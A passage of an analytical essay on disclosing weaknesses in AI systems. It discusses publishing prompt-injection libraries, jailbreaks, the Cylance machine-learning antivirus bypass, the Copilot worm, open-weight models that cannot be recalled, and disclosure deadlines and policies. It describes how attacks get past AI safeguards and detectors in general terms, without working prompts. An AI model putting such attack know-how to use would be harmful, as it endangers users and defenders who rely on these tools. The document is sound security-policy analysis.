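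Data on ransomware support part of McKee's case. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware were first discovered through zero-day attacks, and that about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Serious criminals evidently don't always depend on published code. VulnCheck also found that some of the new AI-generated exploit code doesn't work or is misleading, so counting published exploits overstates what attackers gain from them.

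Timing may matter as much as the decision to release. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) analyzed 473 exploited vulnerabilities and concluded that attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days when exploit code came out before a patch. Early release also didn't make companies feel more urgency to fix the problem. This contradicts Schneier's view that publicity forces vendors to hurry, at least for exploit code, but it is not evidence against releasing the code once most users have the patch.

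### Publishing prompts that fool AI models

In November 2025 the same dispute arose over prompt injection. *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) responds to Disesdi Susanna Cox, who had criticized testers for posting libraries of successful attack prompts online. Cox argued that no patch exists for these attacks, that blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly infinite number of variations, and that an attacker can keep altering a single published prompt. On this view, a published prompt is like an exploit for an unpatched vulnerability, which most security people agree should not be released immediately.

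Miessler thinks the prompts are more like Metasploit's exploits, which help defenders learn how attacks work. A defense that stops 50% to 90% of attacks is still worth having. He also writes that responsible testers withhold the exact prompts that worked on a client and share only the technique or category. He says most attackers, "especially the good ones," learn nothing new from what researchers publish.

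Beginners are the greater concern, however. Miessler's better argument is that nearly any attacker will soon be able to have an AI model build an automated prompt-injection system with a single request. If so, a published library would give beginners little help that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. But he wrote that this was "extremely close," which implies that it had not fully happened.

Miessler's range for how well defenses work also covers very different situations. In the earlier model with invented numbers, publishing a weakness with a defense that stops 90% of the harm is better than silence if more than a tenth of attackers already know about it. If the defense stops only 50%, more than half must already know. Miessler doesn't cite measurements for either figure. He says his own AI system's research gave mixed results but suggested that defenders gain more, which is thin evidence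 for such a large question.

### Published research as training data

AI also lets published research reach attackers indirectly. Developers train many models on text collected from the internet, including security research. Fussell points out that an inexperienced attacker used to need time to read about a technique, set up a laboratory and work through failed attempts. Defenders could use that delay. A model that has learned from the research can now do much of the work, so an attacker may benefit from a paper without knowing it exists.

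Fussell expects researchers to respond by moving their newest work into private groups. He admits this would make the field harder for newcomers to enter and would hurt vendors that build their detection from public research. The worry that models learn from offensive research is plausible, but Fussell does not measure how much any model learned from it.

One paper probably contributes very little to a model trained on an enormous amount of text, particularly if other people have described the same technique. A researcher could therefore correctly say that withholding one paper would make no difference to what models can do. But thousands of researchers could say the same, and their papers together might make a large difference. A rule based only on the uplift from each publication would not account for this combined effect.

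Training also takes time, and by the time a new model comes out, many users of ordinary software will have patched a vulnerability described in its training data. The delay protects an AI security tool less. If retraining has only reduced the scanner's miss rate to 15%, a model trained a year ago on a description of that class of failure may still be useful to an attacker. For attacks in the next few days, a bigger concern is that anyone can give a new paper to an existing model and ask for help using it.

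### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

If attackers can use AI to exploit a published weakness, defenders can use it to repair that weakness. In October 2026, Heldt, Turk and colleagues compared the two abilities in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* Models might do well on public tests because they have already seen the answers, so the researchers used five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. Some contained real vulnerabilities that the researchers had reported privately and that nobody had yet patched. AI agents tried either to exploit a flaw or to repair it without breaking the software, and a program with fixed rules, rather than an AI model, graded the results from 0 to 1.

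| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. Heldt and colleagues compared seven systems, of which four scored higher at attack and three at repair. They warn that the two tasks have different standards of success, so a higher attack score doesn't translate directly into an advantage. They also chose software they knew well, which makes the five environments a poor sample of software in general.

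The repairs often failed when an attacker could respond to them. In each of 117 rounds, a defending agent changed the code, and an attacking agent that could read the change tried to defeat it. The attacker won 115 rounds. That count overstates the attacker's success, because a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the repair broke the program, and the rounds weren't independent, since they came from continuing sessions. In separate tests, after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another one still worked in 92 of 524 cases.

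In this study, "help" means what an AI system can do alone. The experiments did not compare people with and without AI, or attackers with and without a publication, so they don't measure uplift as defined here. One small part comes closer, in which Heldt and colleagues gave some agents hints about where in the code the flaw was. In nine matched pairs of repairs, the hint helped once and made no difference eight times. In seven pairs of attacks, the result with the hint was better once, worse twice and the same four times. The hints gave the attackers no visible benefit, but seven pairs are far too few to weigh against the large effect that Fang and colleagues found, and some of the attack pairs also differed in their settings.

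All these agents were repairing code, and none had to retrain a detector, so the results may not carry over to malware scanners.

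## Whether defenders can act on what they learn

The last premise of the information-asymmetry argument is that defenders who learn of a weakness can act on it. With ordinary software, this usually means installing a patch. Defenders can respond to a weakness in an AI security tool by removing it, blocking known instances of it, redesigning the system around it, or relying on the tool less. The lack of a patch is therefore not a decisive reason against publishing.

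### Four responses

To remove the weakness from the university team's scanner, the vendor would have to cut the miss rate on evasive files to about 1%, the rate the vendor measured on everyday malware. Only the vendor can attempt this, and even retraining that cut the rate to 15% would not remove the weakness.

Blocking known instances is much easier. The vendor could put the 400 missed files on a list and send it to every customer the same day. If the team then repeated its test, the scanner would miss none of the original 1,000 files but would still miss about 40% of 1,000 new files of the same kind. The vendor could truthfully say that it had blocked every file in the report, and a customer could easily conclude that the scanner now worked.

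Redesigning the system means changing what surrounds the model, rather than the model itself, so that the model fails less often or its failures do less damage. The vendor could check the model's verdicts against older detection methods. A hospital could separate the computers that open email attachments from those that hold patient records.

A buyer can also rely on the scanner less, for example by adding a second scanner, backing up files more often or removing the product from its most sensitive machines. These steps overlap with redesign, but a buyer can start them without the vendor's help.

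| Response | Who can take it | Rough speed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the weakness | Vendor | Weeks to months, if it is possible | Nothing |
| Blocking known instances | Vendor, sometimes buyers | Hours to days | Every variation that isn't on the list |
| Redesigning the system | Vendor, or whoever builds the tool into a larger system | Days to years | Some failures, with less harm from each |
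| Relying on the tool less | Buyers | From the same day | The weakness, plus the cost of other protection |

### The Cylance case

On July 18, 2019, the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get almost any known malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied mainly on machine learning. BlackBerry had bought the product's maker, Cylance, for $1.4 billion. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance said its product could detect new malicious files two years before anyone created them.

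Skylight's Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini tried their bypass on 384 malicious files, and about 84% got through. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its internal tests. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#489481* (2019) gives both figures and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

Skylight did not tell Cylance about the bypass before going public. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity, in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that he and Zini did not consider the problem a software vulnerability. AI vendors sometimes decline reports for the same reason, so without agreed terms, a researcher may not send a report or a vendor may not accept it. Skylight also said it was mainly concerned with the idea of relying on AI alone, and that Cylance was only the test case. That may explain why Skylight wanted publicity, but not why it couldn't tell Cylance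 first.

Skylight described its approach in general terms but withheld a detail needed to build the bypass. Ashkenazy told Integris IT, an IT services company, that the omission was meant to protect Cylance's customers. After publishing, he and Zini gave Cylance all the technical information it needed for a fix.

The missing detail probably protected customers for only a short time. Ashkenazy said the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in total. A skilled attacker who bought the product and read the public account might have needed less time.

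BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem and promised an automatic fix within days. On July 21, three days after the announcement, it said it had corrected the scoring on its own servers and would update customers' machines over the next few days. It had added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the parts that were easiest to manipulate. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reported that the company also disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as universal, saying it worked against one component in certain circumstances.

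The two sides had disagreed beforehand about how long a fix would take. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that retraining would not take long once he had the details. Ashkenazy expected a "costly and complex process" because it would be hard to correct the model without losing accuracy or causing more false alarms. He thought that Cylance could quickly block the specific trick but that attackers would easily get around the block.

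Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still mislead the model. It based this mainly on similar models in other fields, such as face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether malware files were different. Its note gives no success rate for attacks on the patched product. Permeh may therefore have been right about how fast Cylance could respond, and Ashkenazy right that the underlying weakness would last.

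In the meantime, buyers could follow Cylance's advice to restrict administrator accounts and turn on two of the product's other protections. CERT/CC recommended other layers of detection, such as scanning on email servers, even for customers who had the patch. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) passed on this advice on August 2. The note lists no CVE record, so automated checks would probably have missed the problem, as with the weaknesses Guan reported.

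The medical equipment maker BD had built CylancePROTECT into some of its products. BD's *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT® Bypass Vulnerability* lists nine of them and says that BD was still validating the fix, so a patch that Cylance produced in days could take longer to reach a hospital laboratory. The bulletin also tells customers to back up their data, which they could do at once. BD had no reports of anyone using the bypass against its products.

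Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called Skylight's method of disclosure "completely irresponsible." Integris IT also objected that going public first had put users at risk. Cylance's quick response strengthens this criticism, because a week or two of notice would probably have been enough for most customers to have the patch before the news came out. But Cylance may have worked through the weekend only because the news was already public, and one case can't show how fast it would have acted on a private report.

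### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

In April 2025, the security researcher Michael Bargury argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (Bargury, 2025) that private reporting does not suit prompt injection at all. When a vendor blocks one prompt, he writes, another that works often turns up the same day. If the vendor calls the problem fixed, defenders stop worrying about a risk they still face. An attacker who takes control of an AI agent can use it to do anything it can do for its user. Bargury therefore regards successful prompts as demonstrations that let buyers judge how much risk a vendor has chosen to accept.

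Bargury still sees a place for private reports about an agent's architecture, since a vendor can make a risky design choice by mistake and correct it. But he wants people to treat individual prompts like malware, which defenders share publicly as soon as possible.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about repairs, saying that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They told Google that a few examples are enough to block a whole class. If so, a private report can protect users against much more than the prompt it contains. They also mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Blocking one of so many would achieve very little, but blocking a class might remove a large share of them.

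Part of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different problems. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a chemical weapon needs a particular kind of answer, and a developer can train a filter to recognize such answers however the person phrased the question. An attacker who uses prompt injection may want an AI agent to send an email or open a file, which its owner asks it to do every day. A class of attacks is harder to block when the harmful action looks the same as a useful one.

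Neither side gives enough evidence to settle the rest. Bargury doesn't count how often a new prompt appears after a vendor blocks an old one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how much of a class of attacks still gets through after a fix, or how long the protection lasts. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports a self-spreading prompt injection that survived months of attempts to mitigate it. This fits Bargury's view, but we would also expect a single case like this if most fixes worked.

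Even if Bargury is right that nobody can fix prompt injection, it doesn't follow that researchers should publish every successful prompt. His comparison with malware has a gap, which he partly acknowledges when he says that defenders share a file's "hash," a digital fingerprint that lets them recognize the file without having it. A prompt's hash would match only that exact wording, so a researcher would have to reveal something about the prompt itself to give defenders anything more useful.

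Disesdi Susanna Cox, the critic of published prompt libraries, started from much the same premise as Bargury but reached the opposite conclusion. Cox mainly asked whether vendors could stop the attacks, while Bargury asked whether buyers could make better choices. A researcher can accept both points by telling buyers about the risk without posting working prompts.

### What laboratories and cyber agencies now advise

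Public bodies have largely accepted the pessimistic view of prompt injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the technical reason for this view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, a database runs text from an outsider as a command. Programmers can prevent this by marking which part is the command and which is data, and the database then keeps the two separate.

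A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, whether that came from its developer or from a stranger's email. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or mark which text is data, but these measures only make mistakes less likely. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

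David C recommends using fixed rules outside the model to limit what an AI system can do. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should not have access to tools that its owner wouldn't let those strangers use. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C also warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase them, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

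Such redesign can take a long time to spread, even for a weakness with a complete technical remedy, such as SQL injection. People first described it in the 1990s, but David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010 and that safer designs became normal only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

Australia's cyber agency says prompt injection cannot be fixed and urges controls on the software around the model (iTnews, *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*). In August 2026 the NCSC called for oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running an agent in an isolated environment (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

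OpenAI has said much the same about its own products, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company caps the refunds. Similarly, OpenAI's software tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

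OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that its design limits the rest, but it gives no failure rate for the whole system. It does report that one attack from 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing. Outside researchers had reported that attack to OpenAI, which later published much of the attack's text, so an attack reported to a vendor can still become public.

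OpenAI also still tries to block attacks. It describes a "rapid response loop" for its Atlas browser, in which it searches for new attacks itself and quickly ships defenses against them. This is closer to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend, and it can lower the risk even if OpenAI has to keep doing it indefinitely.

The case for redesign also applies to AI security tools. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reported in *ALIBI* (July 2026) that all four AI vulnerability detectors they attacked failed in more than 90% of tests on one type of fault, and that structural changes helped more than added instructions.

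### Acting without a fix

Buyers can reduce their reliance on a tool even when its vendor can do nothing about a weakness. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States tell organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work, or whether a repetitive task is necessary at all. Buyers can follow this advice without knowing how any particular attack works.

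The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly warns security managers that AI can improve their defenses but does not replace basic security. A hospital can't learn from that warning whether its own scanner misses 5% of evasive files or 40%, and it would probably spend very different amounts on extra protection in each case.

Suppose every hospital that uses the university team's scanner reads about the 40% miss rate and adds a second scanner, which catches half of the files the first one misses. The share that gets through falls to 20%, even though the vendor has changed nothing. If harm falls in proportion, publication does more good than harm unless it at least doubles the number of attackers who know how to exploit the weakness. Publishing only the miss rate would probably add very few such attackers.

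However, not every hospital would act. If a third of them added the second scanner, total harm would fall by only a sixth, and publication would stop being worthwhile once the number of informed attackers grew by 20%. Hospitals with no process for assessing AI tools might never notice the result, and some that noticed it might not have the money or staff to respond.

Relying on a tool less also has drawbacks. If two scanners each wrongly flag 1% of safe files, using both could raise the rate to almost 2%, and somebody has to check those files. Buyers can also overreact. A hospital that removed the scanner without replacing it would lose a product that still caught 60% of evasive files and 99% of everyday malware. A published miss rate for evasive files therefore helps buyers most when it comes with the miss rate for everyday malware and some advice about what to do.

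These are still reasons to ask how many buyers will act and how well. The objection that a weakness cannot be patched addresses only part of Shevlane and Dafoe's question about solutions. It is a strong argument against publishing working attacks, which could help attackers for years, but a much weaker one against telling buyers that a tool often fails.

### Model weights that nobody can recall

Acting on a known weakness becomes harder once a developer releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can publish a better version, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have.

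When defenders run the model themselves, publicity may be the only way to reach them. A bank might download a vulnerability detector to keep its code on its own computers. The developer may not know that the bank has a copy and can't update it automatically, but the bank wants the detector to work, so it has good reason to replace it after a public warning. Attackers can also read the warning and compare the old version with the new one, as they can with patched software. Banks that are slow to update are then at greater risk than before.

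Chatbot safeguards are a harder case because the person running the model may want to misuse it. That person can keep the old version instead of updating. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers don't help because the model no longer runs there, and the attacker also controls the rest of the system.

In the earlier model with invented numbers, the case for publishing depends on how much harm the fix removes. When attackers keep the old copy, the fix doesn't reduce the harm they can do with it. Publishing a working jailbreak then can't reduce that harm either, and will increase it if any of them didn't already know the jailbreak. The increase may be small for skilled attackers, who can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Beginners would gain more, because copying a paragraph is much easier than retraining a model.

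Other people can still stop relying on the safeguards. For example, a company that sells dangerous chemicals could check its customers more carefully if it learned that a widely available model often fails to refuse requests about chemical weapons. The developer could also decide not to release the weights of its next model, or delay them until the safeguards work better. Neither step requires publishing a working jailbreak. But the best time to report the weakness in the current model was before its release, when the developer could still have withheld the weights.

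## Software disclosure rules applied to AI weaknesses

A researcher who finds a weakness in an AI security tool usually has to rely on the disclosure rules of software security, which finders and vendors have argued about for decades. Those rules work best for a fault that one vendor can locate in its code and remove. Neither the university team's 40% miss rate nor a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is that kind of fault.

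### The steps and the deadlines

Suppose a researcher finds an ordinary software vulnerability: the malware scanner accepts updates without checking who sent them. The researcher reports this privately to the vendor, with instructions for reproducing it. The vendor's engineers confirm the problem and judge how serious it is. Both sides keep the vulnerability secret during the embargo while the engineers write and test a patch. Once customers can install the patch, the vendor and the researcher publish the vulnerability, usually with a CVE record. They may hold back the full technical details for a few more weeks to give customers time to update.

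The Zero Day Initiative, a program that acquires vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, has a timetable for vendors that never answer. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, it writes again if it hears nothing for five business days, and after five more it may look for an intermediary. It may publish 15 business days after its first attempt to contact the vendor.

A researcher working alone can escalate a report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center first checks the report and may decline a valid one because the problem is minor or its staff are busy. If it accepts the report, it contacts the vendor. Before publication, it may also tell anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, including vendors whose products are unaffected and operators of critical infrastructure.

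A deadline keeps the vendor from extending the embargo forever. The main ones differ a good deal.

| Organization | Time before publication | If attackers already use the vulnerability | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days (3 if attackers use it) |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter, case by case | Negotiable |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 30 days to replace a faulty patch for a critical bug | Rare |
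| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if severity is high or critical, otherwise 45 | 7 days | 14 days (7 if attackers use it) |

Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors 90 days to patch a reported vulnerability. If the vendor patches it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so a vulnerability patched on day 47 is published on day 77. If no patch arrives, the team publishes on day 90. In July 2025, the team also began naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without describing the vulnerability (Willis, 2025).

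Since October 2000, CERT/CC has published vulnerabilities after 45 days, with or without a patch, under a rule it announced on Bugtraq (CERT/CC, 2000). In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center says it thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organization and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. But it also won't wait indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no responsible publication often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

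### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and to 45 for all others. The change applies to vulnerabilities reported from January 1, 2027. Anthropic will also try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence instead of 30, and will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45.

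These rules cover vulnerabilities that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not what outsiders report to Anthropic, so they set no deadline for fixing a jailbreak of Claude.

Anthropic's reason is that the 90-day deadline was based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. It thinks AI has undermined both. It allows exceptions, such as for critical infrastructure that is hard to update and problems that require a change to a technical standard. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds an exception for patterns that affect many projects, where the company aims to give every maintainer the necessary information and support before it publishes.

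Vendors' fix times for bugs reported by Project Zero give some idea of how demanding the new deadlines are. In early November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from that year that vendors had resolved, in a median of 42 days. Vendors resolved 54 within 90 days, but only 29 within 45 and 19 within 30. Another 44 reports were open and within their deadline, and six were overdue, five of them in Android or Google's Pixel phones.

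At that pace, two-thirds of the resolved reports would have missed a 30-day deadline. But the vendors knew they had 90 days, and some would probably have worked faster with less time. The Zero Day Initiative says cutting its deadline from 180 days to 120 helped reduce the time vendors took, although it gives no figures.

The burden also falls unevenly. In Project Zero's list, the volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel took between 7 and 31 days, and those behind FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, took no more than four. Samsung took between 36 and 94 days. These are well-known projects and large companies, however, so their times are a poor guide to how long someone who maintains a program alone in their spare time would take.

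Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible, and to agree on a pace before sending one project many findings. It also offers eligible maintainers free scans and six months of free access to Claude. Maintainers still need time to check any AI-written patches.

### Whether embargoes are obsolete

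Some maintainers would go further and drop the embargo altogether. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, wrote to a security mailing list that his projects were receiving an endless flood of reports from people using language models. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes his message. Stanley was tempted to assume that if a researcher had found a vulnerability with a language model, anyone else could easily find it too, which would make an embargo pointless. He also worried that AI companies train on what users type, so one user's secret vulnerability might turn up in another user's answer, though he gave no example of this happening.

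Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, pointed out that secrecy also has drawbacks and can delay a patch. If a criminal finds the same vulnerability with the same tool, attacks may begin while the maintainers are still keeping it secret. He suggested that a duplicate report could be a signal to end the embargo and hurry.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, ROI AI (2026) replied to Bachmeyer that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and gives attackers a plan. ROI AI said it had found vulnerabilities itself by looking for engineers who described them in public. Bachmeyer suspected that ROI AI was a machine promoting a product. The argument is serious whoever wrote it, since the maintainer of cohttp saw suspicious probes about ten minutes after he posted a fix.

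Whether an embargo reduces harm before a fix depends on how much it delays the fix and how many attackers already know of the vulnerability. Suppose maintainers can fix a vulnerability in 10 days if they work in public, which informs every attacker, or in 40 days under an embargo. Working in public then does less harm only if more than a quarter of attackers already know. If the embargo lengthens the work to only 12 days, more than 83% must already know for working in public to do less harm.

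Stanley's assumption is only about how easily others could find the vulnerability, so a public report would still save some work for attackers who have not found it. Embargoes therefore still protect people in many cases, but for less time than they used to, which is a reason to shorten them rather than abandon them. If there were a 1% chance each day that somebody else found a vulnerability, it would have a 74% chance of staying private for 30 days and a 40% chance of staying private for 90.

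OpenAI has argued that disclosure should still happen in stages when a vulnerability affects many products. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's five-stage plan, which grew out of a two-month response to vulnerabilities in PHP, a language that runs many websites. A small group first builds and tests the fix. Organizations that have to adapt it, such as hosting companies, get early notice, followed by governments and then by a wider circle of distributors and operators. Public guidance comes after the patch. Without this head start, attackers could study the patch while many website operators were still waiting for a version they could install.

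The PHP case also supports the other side. The security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find one of the vulnerabilities, and another company, Wiz, found the same one independently. OpenAI asks how long such embargoes should last and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that a process based on people and trust is still needed despite AI's speed. Segitz (2026) was less sure, and in *Coordinated disclosure is dead. Is it?*, a talk to open-source developers, admitted to having no solution and asked the audience to look for one.

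### What an embargo takes for granted

These arguments mostly concern rediscovery, but an embargo also assumes that one vendor is responsible, the fault is specific, a fix is feasible, and the two sides agree on how serious the problem is. The missing update check satisfies all of these conditions. The scanner's miss rate satisfies some, and a jailbreak that gets dangerous answers from four companies' models satisfies fewer.

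Only one company can retrain the university team's scanner, so the team knows whom to tell. Equipment makers may have built the scanner into their own products, as BD did with Cylance's, and would need notice too. With the jailbreak, four companies have to act, and the embargo has to last until the slowest has finished. If each has an 80% chance of blocking the jailbreak within 60 days, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is about 41%. More people also have to keep the secret, and if each company has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 19%.

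Everyone can tell when a specific fault has been fixed. The vendor adds the missing check, the researcher tries the attack again, and it fails. Repeating the team's test can't confirm that a scanner's miss rate has improved in the same way, because the scanner may only be blocking the 400 known files. The two sides could agree on a target, such as a miss rate of 15% on files the vendor has never seen, but they would have to negotiate it before the embargo began. Similarly, blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak shows very little about whether a reworded version will work.

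Some disclosure deadlines apply even when there is no fix. CERT/CC, for example, would publish after 45 days anyway. But without a fix, customers gain less from the embargo. When a patch is on the way, customers who haven't been told about the weakness at least get the patch at the end. If retraining can't remove the weakness, they may wait just as long for a slightly better scanner, when they could have added a second one on the first day had they known.

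The Zero Day Initiative's rule for faulty patches comes closer to this situation. It sets a new deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the severity, how much protection the patch gives and whether attacks are likely. A scanner that still misses 15% of evasive files after retraining is a little like software with a partial patch. But a second deadline is useful only if a second attempt can do much better than the first.

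The severity of a weakness often determines the embargo deadline. Anthropic gives 30 days for a serious software vulnerability and 45 for a lesser one, and generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious it is. With AI weaknesses, severity can be harder to agree on. If the scanner misses 1% of everyday files but 40% of files from a determined attacker, its vendor could cite the first figure and call the problem minor, while the team could cite the second and call it critical. The four companies could also reasonably disagree about the severity of the jailbreak, since it is more dangerous in a model that is more capable in chemistry.

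Attackers are more likely to have discovered some parts of a finding than others. More of them will have got a file past the scanner than will have noticed which category most of the misses fall into. Keeping the category private for 60 days may protect customers, but hiding the fact that attackers can get past the scanner protects almost nobody. Similarly, a long embargo is easier to justify for a jailbreak that took months of unusual work than for a universal jailbreak that combines simple public techniques, since other people have probably found some of those too.

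### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to account for some of these differences in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026. The policy divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly defined, is widely agreed to be undesirable, meaningfully helps malicious people cause near-term harm, and has a specific and feasible technical fix.

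Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it, and generally publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. They can agree on a longer period if the developer is making an honest effort. For behavioral flaws such as flattery, manipulation and harmful responses to people in distress, Transluce decides case by case whether to notify the developer at all. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect people or only keep them from choosing a safer product.

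This approach applies the usual embargo only to weaknesses with a specific fault and a feasible fix, so it doesn't assume that every weakness has both. The difficulty is then deciding which weaknesses qualify. Transluce classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, which presupposes that developers can fix them. Someone who agrees with Bargury that blocking one prompt just leads to another might say that universal jailbreaks don't meet Transluce's own definition.

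The scanner's miss rate is also hard to classify. The misses could help attackers, as a security vulnerability does, but retraining would only reduce them. If Transluce's questions about behavioral flaws were the only test, the team would have a good case for publishing the 40% figure early, because the figure would be useful to buyers but not to attackers.

Transluce also allows itself to withhold some attack examples from the developer so that it can later test whether a fix works on examples the developer hasn't seen. The university team could do the same by giving the vendor 300 of the 400 missed files and keeping 100. If the retrained scanner caught all 300 but still missed 90 of the other 100, the vendor would have done little more than block known files. If the scanner missed about 37 of the 100, the overall miss rate would have fallen from 40% to roughly 15%, assuming it still caught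 the files it caught before. The vendor would have fewer files to learn from, but both sides could check whether the fix worked on other files.

If a flaw is likely to affect other companies' systems, Transluce may warn those companies too. This helps address the assumption that only one vendor is involved, but the policy does not specify how several companies would agree on a disclosure date. Transluce still decides alone how serious a flaw is. It may also skip advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor or have a record of retaliating against researchers, and it may withhold dangerous details permanently. A confidentiality agreement with a developer can override the other rules, and Transluce then promises only a good-faith effort to follow the spirit of those rules.

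The policy exists partly because of the AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance*, so it wrote the policy and also helped create the demand for it.

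A published policy lets a developer know in advance what an evaluator will do, and makes it harder for the evaluator to favor a friendly company. It doesn't make different evaluators agree. One evaluator could give a developer 30 days and another could give the same developer 120, and both would comply with the requirement.

The standard's independence rules have drawn criticism too. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop companies from using future access to influence evaluators. This affects disclosure because an evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to call a flaw minor or extend an embargo. Bak-Coleman's examples show what the rules would permit, but they don't show that evaluators have done it.

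### A common scale for severity

The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic developed with other companies addresses the disagreement over severity. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic describes it as an early draft. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below.

A grader scores a jailbreak on four points:

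- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily attackers could obtain it

The total gives a provisional level. The grader can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is always CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale therefore measures uplift much as the third premise of the information-asymmetry argument requires.

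It also makes severity depend partly on disclosure. A jailbreak gets the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and the highest if it is public. Publishing a jailbreak may therefore increase its severity. This is sensible as a measure of current danger, but a company and a researcher who want to set an embargo need to agree on whether to use the score before or after publication.

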